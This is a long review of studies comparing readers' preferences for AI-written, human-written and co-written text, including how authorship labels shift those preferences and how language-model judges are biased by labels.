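In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4 the abstracts of fifty articles published in ten leading medical journals in 2000 and asked it to write a title for each. Then 21 researchers from various fields compared the AI titles with the published ones, believing that the study was about different ways of wording titles. They chose the AI title in 648 of 1,049 judgments (61.8 percent), and 16 of the 21 chose it more often than the human one. If each person were equally likely to favor the AI or human titles, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would happen less than 3 percent of the time.

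The AI titles had a larger lead for matching the abstract (7.9 against 6.7 out of 10) than for making people want to read on (7.1 against 6.7). The design favored them on matching, because the model saw only the abstract and the raters judged its titles against that abstract. The human titles were also about 25 years old, and Sebo and colleagues acknowledge that fashions in titles may have changed. Two of the listed raters share the initials, city and field of two of the study's authors. If they are the same people, they knew the purpose of the study. But even if both had picked the AI title every time, removing them would leave AI ahead with 58 percent.

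Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, showed 129 patients at an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, two explanations based on the same medical facts. The treating doctor had written one as a routine discharge note, and GPT-5 wrote the other from a summary of that note. The researchers used the same layout for both and aimed for similar lengths. Forty-seven patients preferred the doctor's text, 43 preferred the AI's and 39 preferred neither. Excluding those 39, the AI's win rate was 47.8 percent.

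Patients rated the doctor's text as more empathic than the AI text (4.30 against 3.97 out of 5), but their ratings of clarity, usefulness and trust did not differ significantly. Samardzic and colleagues had expected the AI text to do at least as well on empathy, citing a well-known study in which clinicians found a chatbot's answers to patients more empathic than those of physicians. Their prompt may have contributed to the different result, because they told the model to use a warm tone but also to follow fixed headings, avoid "we" and leave out any closing remark.

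AI did worse in conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a simulation that teaches negotiation. At each of 23 points, participants chose which of two replies from the simulated character fitted the conversation better. A scriptwriter had written one, and a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ninety similar scenarios had generated the other. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of the dialogue. The AI reply won less than half the votes at 20 of the 23 points, and its share ranged from 5 to 68 percent.

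The human replies had an advantage because they came from the same script as the learner's lines, which were fixed in advance. An AI reply could be sensible in itself and still fit badly with what the learner said next.

### The New York Times quiz

The comparison with by far the most readers was a *New York Times* quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, *Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans? Take Our Quiz*, published on 9 March 2026. More than 86,000 readers took it and 54 percent preferred the AI text, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which cites the quiz to support its own findings.

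The quiz had five pairs of short passages. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a blog post that criticises the AI passages in detail, explains that Claude Opus 4.5 saw each human passage and wrote its own version in its own voice. The post gives these results:

| Human passage | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
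| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These shares average 51 percent, but the average was about 58 percent the day after publication, when Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded AI shares of 66, 54, 69, 51 and 48 percent in the five pairs. Later visitors evidently differed from the first ones, or had already read about the quiz.

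This change shows the main weakness of a self-selected sample, which is that adding participants reduces random error but doesn't correct for who chooses to take part. With 86,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point, yet the average moved by more than six points as different people found the page. The quiz results therefore cannot show what share of Americans, or even of *Times* readers, prefer AI writing.

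The quiz does show that tens of thousands of people chose AI passages over those of celebrated writers when they saw both without names. Comparisons between pairs are more reliable than the overall percentage, because mostly the same people judged all five pairs. Support for the AI passage was 21 percentage points higher against Sagan than against Mantel. But the quiz used only one pair of passages per genre, and the subjects differed within pairs, so readers may have been choosing a subject as much as a style. McCarthy's passage, for instance, is about war, while Claude's is about a ruined church.

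The quiz takers also knew that one passage in each pair came from AI. Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people taking such a quiz often guess which passage is human and then say they like it better, because they want to prefer human writing. He thinks they often choose AI because they wrongly associate smooth, clear prose with people and strange or difficult prose with machines. He draws on Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 study of poetry, in which participants identified the source correctly only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

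Read's explanation cannot account for blind preferences in general, though it may well fit the quiz. Raters of scientific titles did not know AI was involved and still preferred the AI-written ones. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, annotators often preferred the answer they thought less human.

### Why the results differ

The effect of expertise is the best established, because the fiction study gave the same texts to MFA readers and general readers. However, MFA readers earned $75 for ten judgments of quality while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the general readers may have read less carefully. Random clicking would have pulled their results towards 50 percent, but they chose the fine-tuned excerpts 70 percent of the time. The experiment cannot rule out that hurried reading favoured the AI text because its prose was easier to take in at speed.

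Training also has a large effect, but it has to suit the task. The fiction models learned one author's style from entire books and then wrote a single excerpt. The role-play model learned from ninety scenarios, had to keep a character consistent through a negotiation, and lost most of the time. The experiments also used different base models, so the amount of training material is only one possible reason for the different results.

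The effect of the human text's quality is harder to judge because none of these experiments gave the same readers both weak and strong human texts for the same task. General readers split roughly evenly between AI text and human text even when the human text was by Moravia or the writers in the *Times* quiz, so a famous author does not guarantee that readers will prefer the human text. A short excerpt may even put a great writer's work at a disadvantage if its effect depends on what came before.

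The studies of each genre also used different readers, models and human-written texts for comparison. AI did well when condensing material it had been given, as with the titles. Zhu and colleagues also found that AI did best at summarising, though its summaries were longer than the human ones. It did worst when answering in character. Literary translation does not fit this pattern. The translator also works from a given text, but readers in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) preferred human translations.

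Many people expect human writers to do better as texts get longer. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) makes this prediction about the *Times* quiz, whose short passages do not require a writer to stay coherent for long. The evidence so far is mixed. In the role-play study, the gap in quality ratings shifted in favour of the human replies by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale between the first and last turns. But the share of people choosing the AI reply did not decline significantly, and different people judged the early and late turns. Farrell's AI stories still did well at 1,300 to 1,700 words, though a novel would be a much harder test.

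### Individual readers behind the average

We can infer little about any one reader from a result of 54 percent for AI. Ludditus chose the AI passage in all five pairs of the *Times* quiz, and *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports the opposite result, with the human passage chosen in all five. Both readers were surprised, but neither score is remarkable. If each person's five choices were unrelated, the shares in the table above imply that about 3 percent of people would still pick AI every time, and almost as many would pick the human passage every time. Among 86,000 people, several thousand would therefore choose the same source all five times without having a consistent preference.

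The titles study is more informative because each person judged fifty pairs. If all 21 raters had shared the same 61.8 percent tendency to choose AI titles, we would expect fewer than one of them to choose the human titles more often by chance, but five did. So the raters differed in taste, and the average describes those five badly.

Readers sometimes disagree more about particular qualities than about the text as a whole. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with a model's paraphrases of them. Some clearly found the originals more trustworthy and authentic, while others strongly favoured the paraphrases on both qualities. In Farrell's library, the AI story with the most first places had a slightly lower average score than the other AI story because its scores varied more.

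These differences matter when everyone gets the same text. At the eye clinic in Split, the overall vote was almost even, but 70 percent of patients had a preference. If the hospital gave every patient the same kind of note, about a third would get the kind they liked less, whichever it chose.

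## Co-written text against text by one author

In the research-abstract experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers chose co-written text more often than text by a person or a model alone, but only when they knew which was which. The 69 readers had backgrounds in machine learning, and most held or were pursuing a doctorate. For each of three papers, they first studied and rated one version of the abstract. They then picked a favourite from three versions shown together: the human-written original, one that a model had written from the paper, and the model's edit of the original.

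Readers picked the AI-edited abstract 45 percent of the time and each of the other two 27 to 28 percent of the time. Readers who knew the source of each abstract picked the AI-edited one 55 percent of the time. Readers who had to guess the source showed no significant preference. The published figures imply that they picked the AI-edited abstract about 34 percent of the time, almost exactly the 33 percent expected from random choice. The gap of about 21 points between the two groups is unlikely to be chance, even after allowing for the three related choices each reader made.

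Knowing about the edits therefore did much more to win these readers over than the edits themselves, which had little effect. Some readers liked the idea of combining an author's understanding with a model's clear prose. One wrote that joint abstracts "seem consistently better than either the author alone" or the model alone. But when readers in the guessing group believed that an abstract was AI-edited, they rated it lower on average, on all five scales, than abstracts they attributed to a person or a model alone. They may have suspected editing because something in the text seemed wrong. They guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, and chance alone would give about 33.

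The experiment is a weak test of what AI editing can do. The editor was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and nobody revised its wording. A researcher who uses AI to edit an abstract can reread the result, restore lost meaning and reject changes that made the abstract worse. The model also had only the original abstract to work from, so it could not add findings missing from it. Readers often complained that the edited abstracts still lacked numbers.

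### Advertisements and campaign messages

Akpinar and colleagues cite an older experiment, by Zhang and Gosline, that separated who drafted a text from who settled its final wording. In 2023, ten professionals from a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling, all in fewer than 100 words. Each professional wrote one text alone. They then wrote another after seeing ChatGPT-4's version, which they could edit or use for ideas. ChatGPT-4 also wrote every text twice, once on its own and once after receiving a professional's solo version. This gave ten texts by each of four methods:

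| Method | Who wrote the first version | Who settled the final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Professional | Professional |
| AI alone | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Human with AI draft | ChatGPT-4 | Professional |
| AI with human draft | Professional | ChatGPT-4 |

Zhang and Gosline then recruited 1,203 people online, each of whom rated ten texts produced by the same method. Participants imagined they were the client, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7, and said how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay for the text. They also rated how much a product interested them or how persuasive they found a campaign message. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three levels of information, with about 100 people for each combination of method and information.

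Participants in the blind condition were told nothing about AI. They were about equally satisfied with text written by AI alone and text that AI had finished from a human draft. They were less satisfied with text that professionals had finished, and no more satisfied when the professionals had started from an AI draft than when they had worked alone. The amounts they offered to pay followed the same pattern, though the differences were modest.

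With partial information, participants read a description of all four methods but did not know which one had produced each text. They still preferred the texts that ChatGPT-4 had finished. This time they were more satisfied with the professionals' work when it started from an AI draft, but they would not pay noticeably more for it.

Participants who knew how each text was produced were slightly more satisfied with the texts by professionals alone than blind participants were, and offered roughly 20 percent more for them. The two groups' ratings of the other three kinds did not differ significantly. Informed participants still rated the texts that ChatGPT-4 had finished at least as highly as the human-written ones.

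Disclosure helped the co-written abstracts but not the co-written advertisements, though the two studies used different readers and tasks. Akpinar and colleagues recruited people who knew language models well and let them compare three labelled versions. Zhang and Gosline's participants came from the general public and saw only one kind of text, so they could not compare it with a purely human version.

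The advertising results also suggest that a human editor can make an AI draft worse. The professionals did relatively better with AI drafts of product advertisements than of campaign messages. Zhang and Gosline attribute this to the professionals keeping more of the AI's wording when the text was mostly product features. But the experiment used only ten short texts per method, and the professionals always wrote their solo text first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The results also reflect GPT-4 and how the professionals worked with it in 2023. The experiment is stronger evidence that the final editor matters than that AI should make the final edits today.

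### People editing AI drafts

In a larger test of human editing, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025, *Accepted with Minor Revisions*) had 297 people with computer science backgrounds edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Some edited the published abstracts of real papers, and others edited abstracts that GPT-4o had written from the same papers' contents. About half of each group knew whether a person or AI had written the draft. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the edited abstract.

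The 159 reviewers did not know who had drafted the 891 edited abstracts. Three reviewers compared each abstract with the published original, and the majority decided. They accepted 73.0 percent of the edited human drafts when the editor had not known the draft's source and 73.6 percent when the editor had known it. For AI drafts, the figures were 70.6 and 77.3 percent. Even that increase was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. AI drafts edited by a person therefore did about as well as human drafts edited by another person.

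These acceptance rates don't measure how often reviewers preferred the new abstracts to the published ones. Reviewers accepted an abstract by moving a slider above its midpoint, which stood for equal quality. But the question asked whether the new version did "adequate justice" to the research, so a reviewer might have moved the slider up just because the abstract was good enough. Hazra and colleagues also didn't send reviewers any unedited AI abstracts, so we cannot tell how much the editing helped.

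Editors who did not know the source of a draft made fewer changes to AI drafts than to human drafts (an average of 245 characters against 310), largely because they found the AI drafts more readable. Editors with doctorates changed the AI drafts more than the human ones. Text described as edited by a person can therefore have had quite different amounts of editing, depending on who the editor was.

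There is better evidence that skilled editing improves AI fiction. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu in which expert editors removed clichés, added detail and repaired awkward constructions in AI writing. Creative-writing experts preferred the edited versions to the unedited ones. This comparison included only AI writing, so it doesn't show whether edited AI stories match good human ones.

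### Four endings to Japanese stories

Asano and Bastos asked 58 readers to rank four endings for each of 25 Japanese stories. A human author wrote each story's opening and one of its endings. ChatGPT-4 wrote a second ending from the opening alone and a third from detailed instructions, and the author and ChatGPT-4 wrote the fourth together. The readers did not know how any of the endings had been written. An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, and the researchers added up each reader's points across the stories.

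| Ending | Average total per reader |
|---|---|
| Co-written | 145.0 |
| Human-written | 139.6 |
| AI-written, detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| AI-written, opening only | 130.7 |

The co-written endings ranked first on average, but their lead over the human-written endings was tiny and not statistically significant. One place in the ranking is worth three points, so a lead of 5.4 points over 25 stories is about 0.07 of a place per story. The co-written endings had a statistically significant lead over the ones ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, but even this was less than a fifth of a place per story.

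Readers disagreed most about the human-written endings, which received some of the highest total scores and some of the lowest. Total scores for the co-written endings varied less. Seven people with experience of writing or literature discussed the stories in focus groups, and some described the co-written endings as polished but lacking originality. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI assistance made the quality more even without clearly raising it. That might suit a publisher who wants few complaints, but perhaps not an author who would rather divide opinion to win devoted readers.

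The method of collaboration varied from story to story. Sometimes ChatGPT-4 wrote most of the ending and a person edited it, sometimes the roles were reversed, and sometimes ChatGPT-4 only gave advice on how to continue. The average therefore cannot show which method worked best. The writers had also already written an ending to the same story, so some of the co-written endings' small lead over the originals could come from having a second attempt.

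### AI suggestions for peer supporters

Co-written text beat human-written text most clearly in a study where AI suggested changes and people decided whether to make them. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online platform where people support each other through personal difficulties. All of them received short empathy training and then replied to ten posts from people seeking help. A randomly chosen group could also ask an AI system for suggestions, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" or adding a question at the end. The writers could accept a suggestion with a click, reword it or ignore it.

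Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups. They judged the AI-assisted group's reply more empathic in 46.88 percent of comparisons, the unassisted group's in 37.39 percent, and the two equal in the rest. The assisted group's win rate is about 56 percent if ties are dropped and about 55 percent if each tie counts as half a win.

The help made the most difference to people who found the task hard. For participants who reported difficulty writing replies, judges preferred the assisted group's replies by 49 percent to 36 percent. For the others, the lead was 45 percent to 42 percent. The comparison may understate the effect of using the suggestions, because about a fifth of the assisted participants never asked for any. But those who did ask may already have been more motivated, so comparing users with non-users would not isolate that effect.

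Sharma and colleagues did not include replies by AI alone, so their experiment shows that a model's suggestions helped volunteers, but not that volunteers with AI write better replies than AI alone. The same gap affects broader claims about collaboration. Shiiku (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did better on average than people alone. If AI alone does better still, such a team can outperform the person even if the person contributes nothing useful.

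The judges also answered a narrow question, about empathy. A person in distress might find a reply highly empathic and still prefer one with practical advice. By contrast, the reader questionnaire in *CoWriter* (2026), a paper on a system for writing with AI, has 19 questions on qualities ranging from tone to grammar.

### Why editing and taking turns can give different results

In *More Human than Human*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) found in two tests, with roughly 500 participants each, that readers preferred stories by a language model alone to stories that interleaved human and AI passages. The researchers had expected the interleaved stories to do better.

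An editor sees the whole text and can make its parts consistent. Writers who take turns must build on whatever they receive, and they may have different ideas about where the story is going. One may introduce a locked door that the other forgets to open. The voice may also change between passages, even when each reads well on its own.

The interleaved stories could have lost without any such problem, though. Suppose readers give a model's passages 7 points and a person's passages 5. A story that alternates between them in equal parts, with no visible joins, should score about 6, so it would lose to the model's own story but beat the person's. If it scored 4, below both, the joins would be the likely cause. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to compare the interleaved stories with stories written by people alone.

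Researchers also need to separate the effect of mixing people with AI from the effect of passing a story from one writer to another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a useful comparison between stories in which a different person does each stage of the writing, much as several screenwriters may work on one script, and stories in which AI does every stage. Both kinds of story go through the same stages, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the writers than to the handovers.

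Editing can produce better text than either writer would have managed alone, because the editor can keep what works and discard the rest. Asano and Bastos mention an extreme case, a story called "The Land of Machine Memory" that won a national competition in China. Its author, Yang, used 66 prompts to generate about 40,000 characters of text and cut them to 5,900. One story chosen because it succeeded is weak evidence of how often the method works. The method also depends on the editor's judgment, and the consulting professionals in 2023 did not improve on ChatGPT-4's drafts.

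Some writers take only ideas from AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. The ideas made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Stories from AI-only chains can also be repetitive. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, two separate chains both produced a plot about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. A pairwise comparison with a human story would miss this repetition, because the reader would see only one of the AI stories.

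### Writers choosing between their own text and AI's

Writers often prefer the AI's text to their own. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list of reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The writers edited this new paragraph, then chose which of the two they would rather use to express their opinion.

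The writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 63.0 percent of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7 percent, with no strict preference in the remaining 21.3 percent. The AI's win rate is 80 percent if ties are excluded and about 74 percent if they are split evenly. Convenience cannot easily explain this, because the writers had already finished their own paragraphs. Of those who preferred the AI paragraph, 52 percent said it reflected their opinion better.

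Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time. Many of these texts were therefore AI-written rather than co-written, except where the model had reworked the writer's own paragraph. Writers preferred the AI paragraph more than half the time, regardless of the material the model started from.

The AI versions represented writers more faithfully when the model started from the writer's own paragraph, but they still noticeably changed how the writer came across. The researchers had other people read the paragraphs without knowing the source and score the impression each writer gave, for example how confident or friendly they seemed. On 100-point scales, scores for the AI version differed from those for the writer's own paragraph by an average of 10.5 points when the model had seen only the rating, 6.0 when the researchers asked it to improve the writer's paragraph, and 4.8 when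 they asked for a rewrite.

These readers also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points higher for being informative and 9.5 points higher for clarity. They did not choose between paragraphs, so the study has no win rate among readers. As with the peer supporters, weaker writing changed most. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3.

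To test whether writers would choose differently if they knew about such changes, the researchers ran a follow-up with 669 new writers. Some saw a warning before editing and again before choosing, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no warning preferred the AI paragraph 57.8 percent of the time, and none of the warnings reliably changed this rate. The warnings were general, however, so a writer could accept that AI often exaggerates and still believe that the paragraph on the screen was accurate.

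Choosing a paragraph for one's own use is also different from choosing one to read. A writer may be glad to see what they meant put more fluently, but a reader has only the text to go on. The paid participants in this study also wrote about randomly assigned subjects, and might have defended their own wording more strongly in a letter to a friend.

### Editing AI text into a personal style

Baumler and colleagues studied more personal writing by asking 81 people to choose from tasks such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. For some tasks, participants planned and wrote the text themselves. For others, they supplied the details, o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it for at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

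The researchers measured style with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author tend to have similar lists. By this measure, editing moved the drafts away from the AI's style and towards the participants'. It also moved them closer to each participant's own writing than to other people's, so participants had done more than make the drafts sound human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut a flowery description of someone's generosity to "an amazing man". Even apparent typing errors made the text more like its editor's other writing.

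The edited texts were still much closer in style to AI text than to what the same people wrote unaided. They also resembled each other more than the unaided texts did. The participants did not seem to notice, since on average they rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. When asked how they would like to write such things in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the AI's text unedited.

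The program may have counted features that people do not regard as part of their style. It also compared each edited text with the participant's writing on different tasks, so some of the distance could reflect the difference between a eulogy and an apology, for example. But the difference in tasks affected both the edited and the unedited AI drafts, so it does not undermine the finding that editing brought the text closer to the participant's own style.

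*It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested co-written text on outside readers, which Baumler and colleagues did not do. Nineteen professional writers worked with both ordinary GPT-4 and a version that imitated their style from samples. Thirty keen readers could not distinguish the co-written passages from the writers' solo work, whether or not the AI had imitated the writer, and most were less worried about such collaboration than the writers were. With only 30 readers, a modest difference could easily go undetected. The readers also didn't know the writers. Someone listening to their partner's wedding vows knows how that person normally talks, and might notice a phrase that nobody else in the room would question.

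## How authorship labels change the choice

Outside experiments, readers usually know or assume something about who wrote a text. They generally like a text less when told that a model wrote it. In several experiments, this label removes the modest preference for AI-written text that readers show when they don't know the source, and in some it leads them to clearly prefer the human-written text. In others, mostly about comforting or advising people, readers still favour the AI text after learning its source.

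### Why researchers swap the labels

Comparing readers who see true labels with readers who see none can understate the effect of labels, because readers without labels may correctly guess who wrote each text. Labels can also change behaviour just by raising the subject of authorship. Joy Buchanan and Will Hickman let people pay for a fact-check of paragraphs written by humans or ChatGPT. Readers who saw authorship labels were more likely to buy a check, but they did not trust the human authors more than ChatGPT, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024).

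Swapping the labels avoids both problems, because the group that sees true labels and the group that sees false ones are both thinking about authorship. The difference between their choices gives the label effect. Averaging their choices isolates the preference for the wording, because each text has carried each label once and the effects of the labels roughly cancel.

The 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how this works. Readers chose the AI-rephrased version of a Wikipedia paragraph 35.2 percent of the time under true labels and 68.4 percent of the time when it carried the human label. The average is 51.8 percent, so readers had almost no preference between the two wordings. The difference, 33.2 points, is the effect of exchanging the labels. A third group saw no labels and chose the AI version 51.2 percent of the time, almost exactly what the average predicts. The other two tasks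 gave similar results:

| Task | AI chosen, no labels | AI chosen, true labels | AI chosen, swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summarising news | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Arguing for a position | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

The paper's abstract puts readers' preference for human-labelled text at "over 30%", which is a different quantity. In the rephrasing task, true labels raised the human text's share from 48.8 to 64.8 percent, a gain of 16 points, or about 33 percent of the original share.

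The texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model in August 2024, so the blind results are weak evidence about current models. The label effect depends more on readers' attitudes, which may also have changed.

The averages also don't show how the effect varies among readers. The rephrasing figures would be the same if a third of readers always picked the text labelled human and the rest ignored the labels. Someone earning 42 cents for a task has a reason to choose by the label, because that is easier than comparing two paragraphs. Part of this very large effect may therefore come from people who barely read the texts.

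### Ninety-nine versions of a quarrel on a bus

Haverals and Martin (2026) applied the same design to literary style in *The Human-Authorship Halo* and found a smaller effect. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells ninety-nine times, each in a different style, a trivial story about a quarrel on a bus. They picked thirty of these versions, in Barbara Wright's English translation, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in the same thirty styles. Each of 556 people then saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched a given style, such as science fiction or Cockney.

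Readers chose the AI passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with true labels, and 61.5 percent with swapped labels. Haverals and Martin define attribution bias as the rate with swapped labels minus the rate with true labels, which here is 13.7 percentage points.

This number is larger than the effect of adding true labels, because swapping the labels gives the AI passage a human label and also takes that label away from its rival. Compared with the blind group, true labels lowered preference for the AI passage by 7.5 points, and false labels raised it by 6.2. The 7.5-point drop is the relevant figure for a magazine that wants to know what true labels would do.

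The published margins of error, about 3 points either way, are what we would expect if all 2,780 judgments were independent, but each person made five. Accounting for this would make the 5-point lead in the blind comparison less certain. The attribution bias is large enough that it would remain.

The wording of the labels is a more serious problem. They read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so one passage had a celebrated author's name and the other a product's. Haverals and Martin also tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". Both pairs produced a bias of about the same size, but they were tested only on language models. Among human readers, Queneau's name could still account for some of the 13.7 points. Zhu and colleagues' plain "Human Generated" label had more than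 twice as large an effect on people, so the bias evidently doesn't depend on a famous name.

Labels may matter less when readers can check whether a passage does what the task required. One exercise, the lipogram, bans the letter "e". Wright's version obeys the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Readers chose GPT-4's version 12 times out of 31 when it was labelled correctly and 6 times out of 33 when it was labelled human, the opposite of the usual pattern. The false human label clearly did not lead most readers to choose a passage that had failed the task, but the reversal itself may be chance, given so few readers and thirty styles in which an odd result could appear.

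### Language models as judges

Haverals and Martin also gave the task to thirteen language models, in tests that ended in mid-2025. The models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4 percent of the time without labels, 29.8 percent with true labels and 64.1 percent with swapped ones. Their attribution bias was 34.3 points, two and a half times that of the human readers, and all thirteen were more biased than the humans. In a second experiment, fourteen models judged passages written by all fourteen, comparing each passage with Queneau's version. The bias was 25.8 points, so it is not specific to GPT-4's writing.

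The models had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. GPT-4's Cockney passage relied on slang, while Wright's used heavy phonetic spelling. The models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with swapped labels. One explanation written under true labels described Wright's version as showing a "deep commitment" to the accent, while another written under swapped labels called it "nearly incomprehensible". In the second experiment, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5 percent of 5,846 matched pairs of judgments.

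The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how a model justifies its choice but may not show what caused it. The human participants gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people also change their standards to suit the label. Haverals and Martin suspect that the models' bias comes from training on human preferences and from training data in which mentions of AI often appear alongside criticism, but they did not compare models before and after preference training to test this. Whatever the cause, researchers who use a language model in place of human readers should hide who or what wrote each text, because the model's reaction to a label is a poor estimate of how human readers would react.

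### Short stories under true and false labels

In Sears and Weisberg's main experiment, each of the 1,682 adults read only one story, so they could not use the label to choose between two. *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the paper that covered 1,498 adults, reports that a human label made stories seem better and more absorbing. AI stories falsely labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

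The label had a smaller effect here than the text did. According to the figures in Il Foglio, the AI stories' lead in quality was twice as large as the boost they got from a human label. If that label helped the human stories about as much, the AI stories would still lead when every story was truthfully labelled. These readers would then be quite different from those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, who turned firmly against the AI text once they saw its label. But there were only six stories, so the AI lead could depend on which human stories the researchers chose.

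In two further studies, 905 other adults read both AI-written and human-written stories and guessed who had written each. They were right 39 percent of the time in one test and 52 percent in the other, which Sears and Weisberg report as no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who claimed expertise in fiction did not. The main experiment relied on readers believing false labels, and people who can't recognise an AI story have little reason to doubt the label on it.

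Readers also penalised the AI label in other experiments with fiction. They gave poor ratings to stories labelled as AI-written whether a person or ChatGPT had written them, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Justin Berg and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, described in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. They tried to remove the penalty by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably worked. Berg calls the penalty "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

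### When the AI text keeps its lead

The results for advice and support are less consistent. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, showed people human and AI answers to popular questions and told half of the participants the source of each answer. Participants preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference was significantly weaker among those who knew the source. Parshakov and colleagues conclude that readers were reacting to the source as well as to quality. Because the other half were told nothing about authorship, the study cannot separate the effect of naming AI from the effect of mentioning authorship at all.

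*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 people read accounts of someone's good or bad experience and compared an AI response with a human one. They rated the AI responses as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew who had written each and even when the human authors were trained crisis responders. But the participants were onlookers, and a person in distress may care more about whether anybody is really listening.

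Patients reacted similarly to replies from a clinic. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Participants were more satisfied with AI-drafted replies than with human ones, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by about 0.1 points, which was less than the AI drafts' advantage.

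The patient survey suggests the simplest explanation for why only some AI texts keep their lead once readers know who wrote them. An AI text stays ahead when readers' preference for its wording is larger than the penalty from the label. In blind comparisons, GPT-4's literary passages were only about 5 points above an even split with Queneau's, so a loss of 7.5 points was enough to erase their lead. The patients' preference for the AI wording was about three times as large as the penalty. This doesn't explain why the penalty itself varies so much between experiments.

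### Why the penalty varies

The effect of an authorship label may depend on genre. Messingschlager and Appel found in 2024 that an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day, and that the effect was smaller for science fiction, as Appel, Malecki and colleagues report. For automated news on subjects such as weather and company results, some studies have found that readers trust AI-written text less, some that they trust it more, and some no difference. A meta-analysis found only small differences, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*. Readers might reasonably care less about who wrote a weather forecast than about who wrote a story.

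But genre can't be the main reason for the gap between the largest and smallest effects. Zhu and colleagues used the same labels and recruitment site for three quite different tasks, and swapping the labels had an effect of 32 to 37 points in all of them. Their readers reacted strongly to the labels even on encyclopedia paragraphs, while Haverals and Martin's reacted less on experimental literature. If people mainly resisted AI in creative work, the reaction should have been stronger for the literature. How the readers were recruited and how the task was laid out probably matter more.

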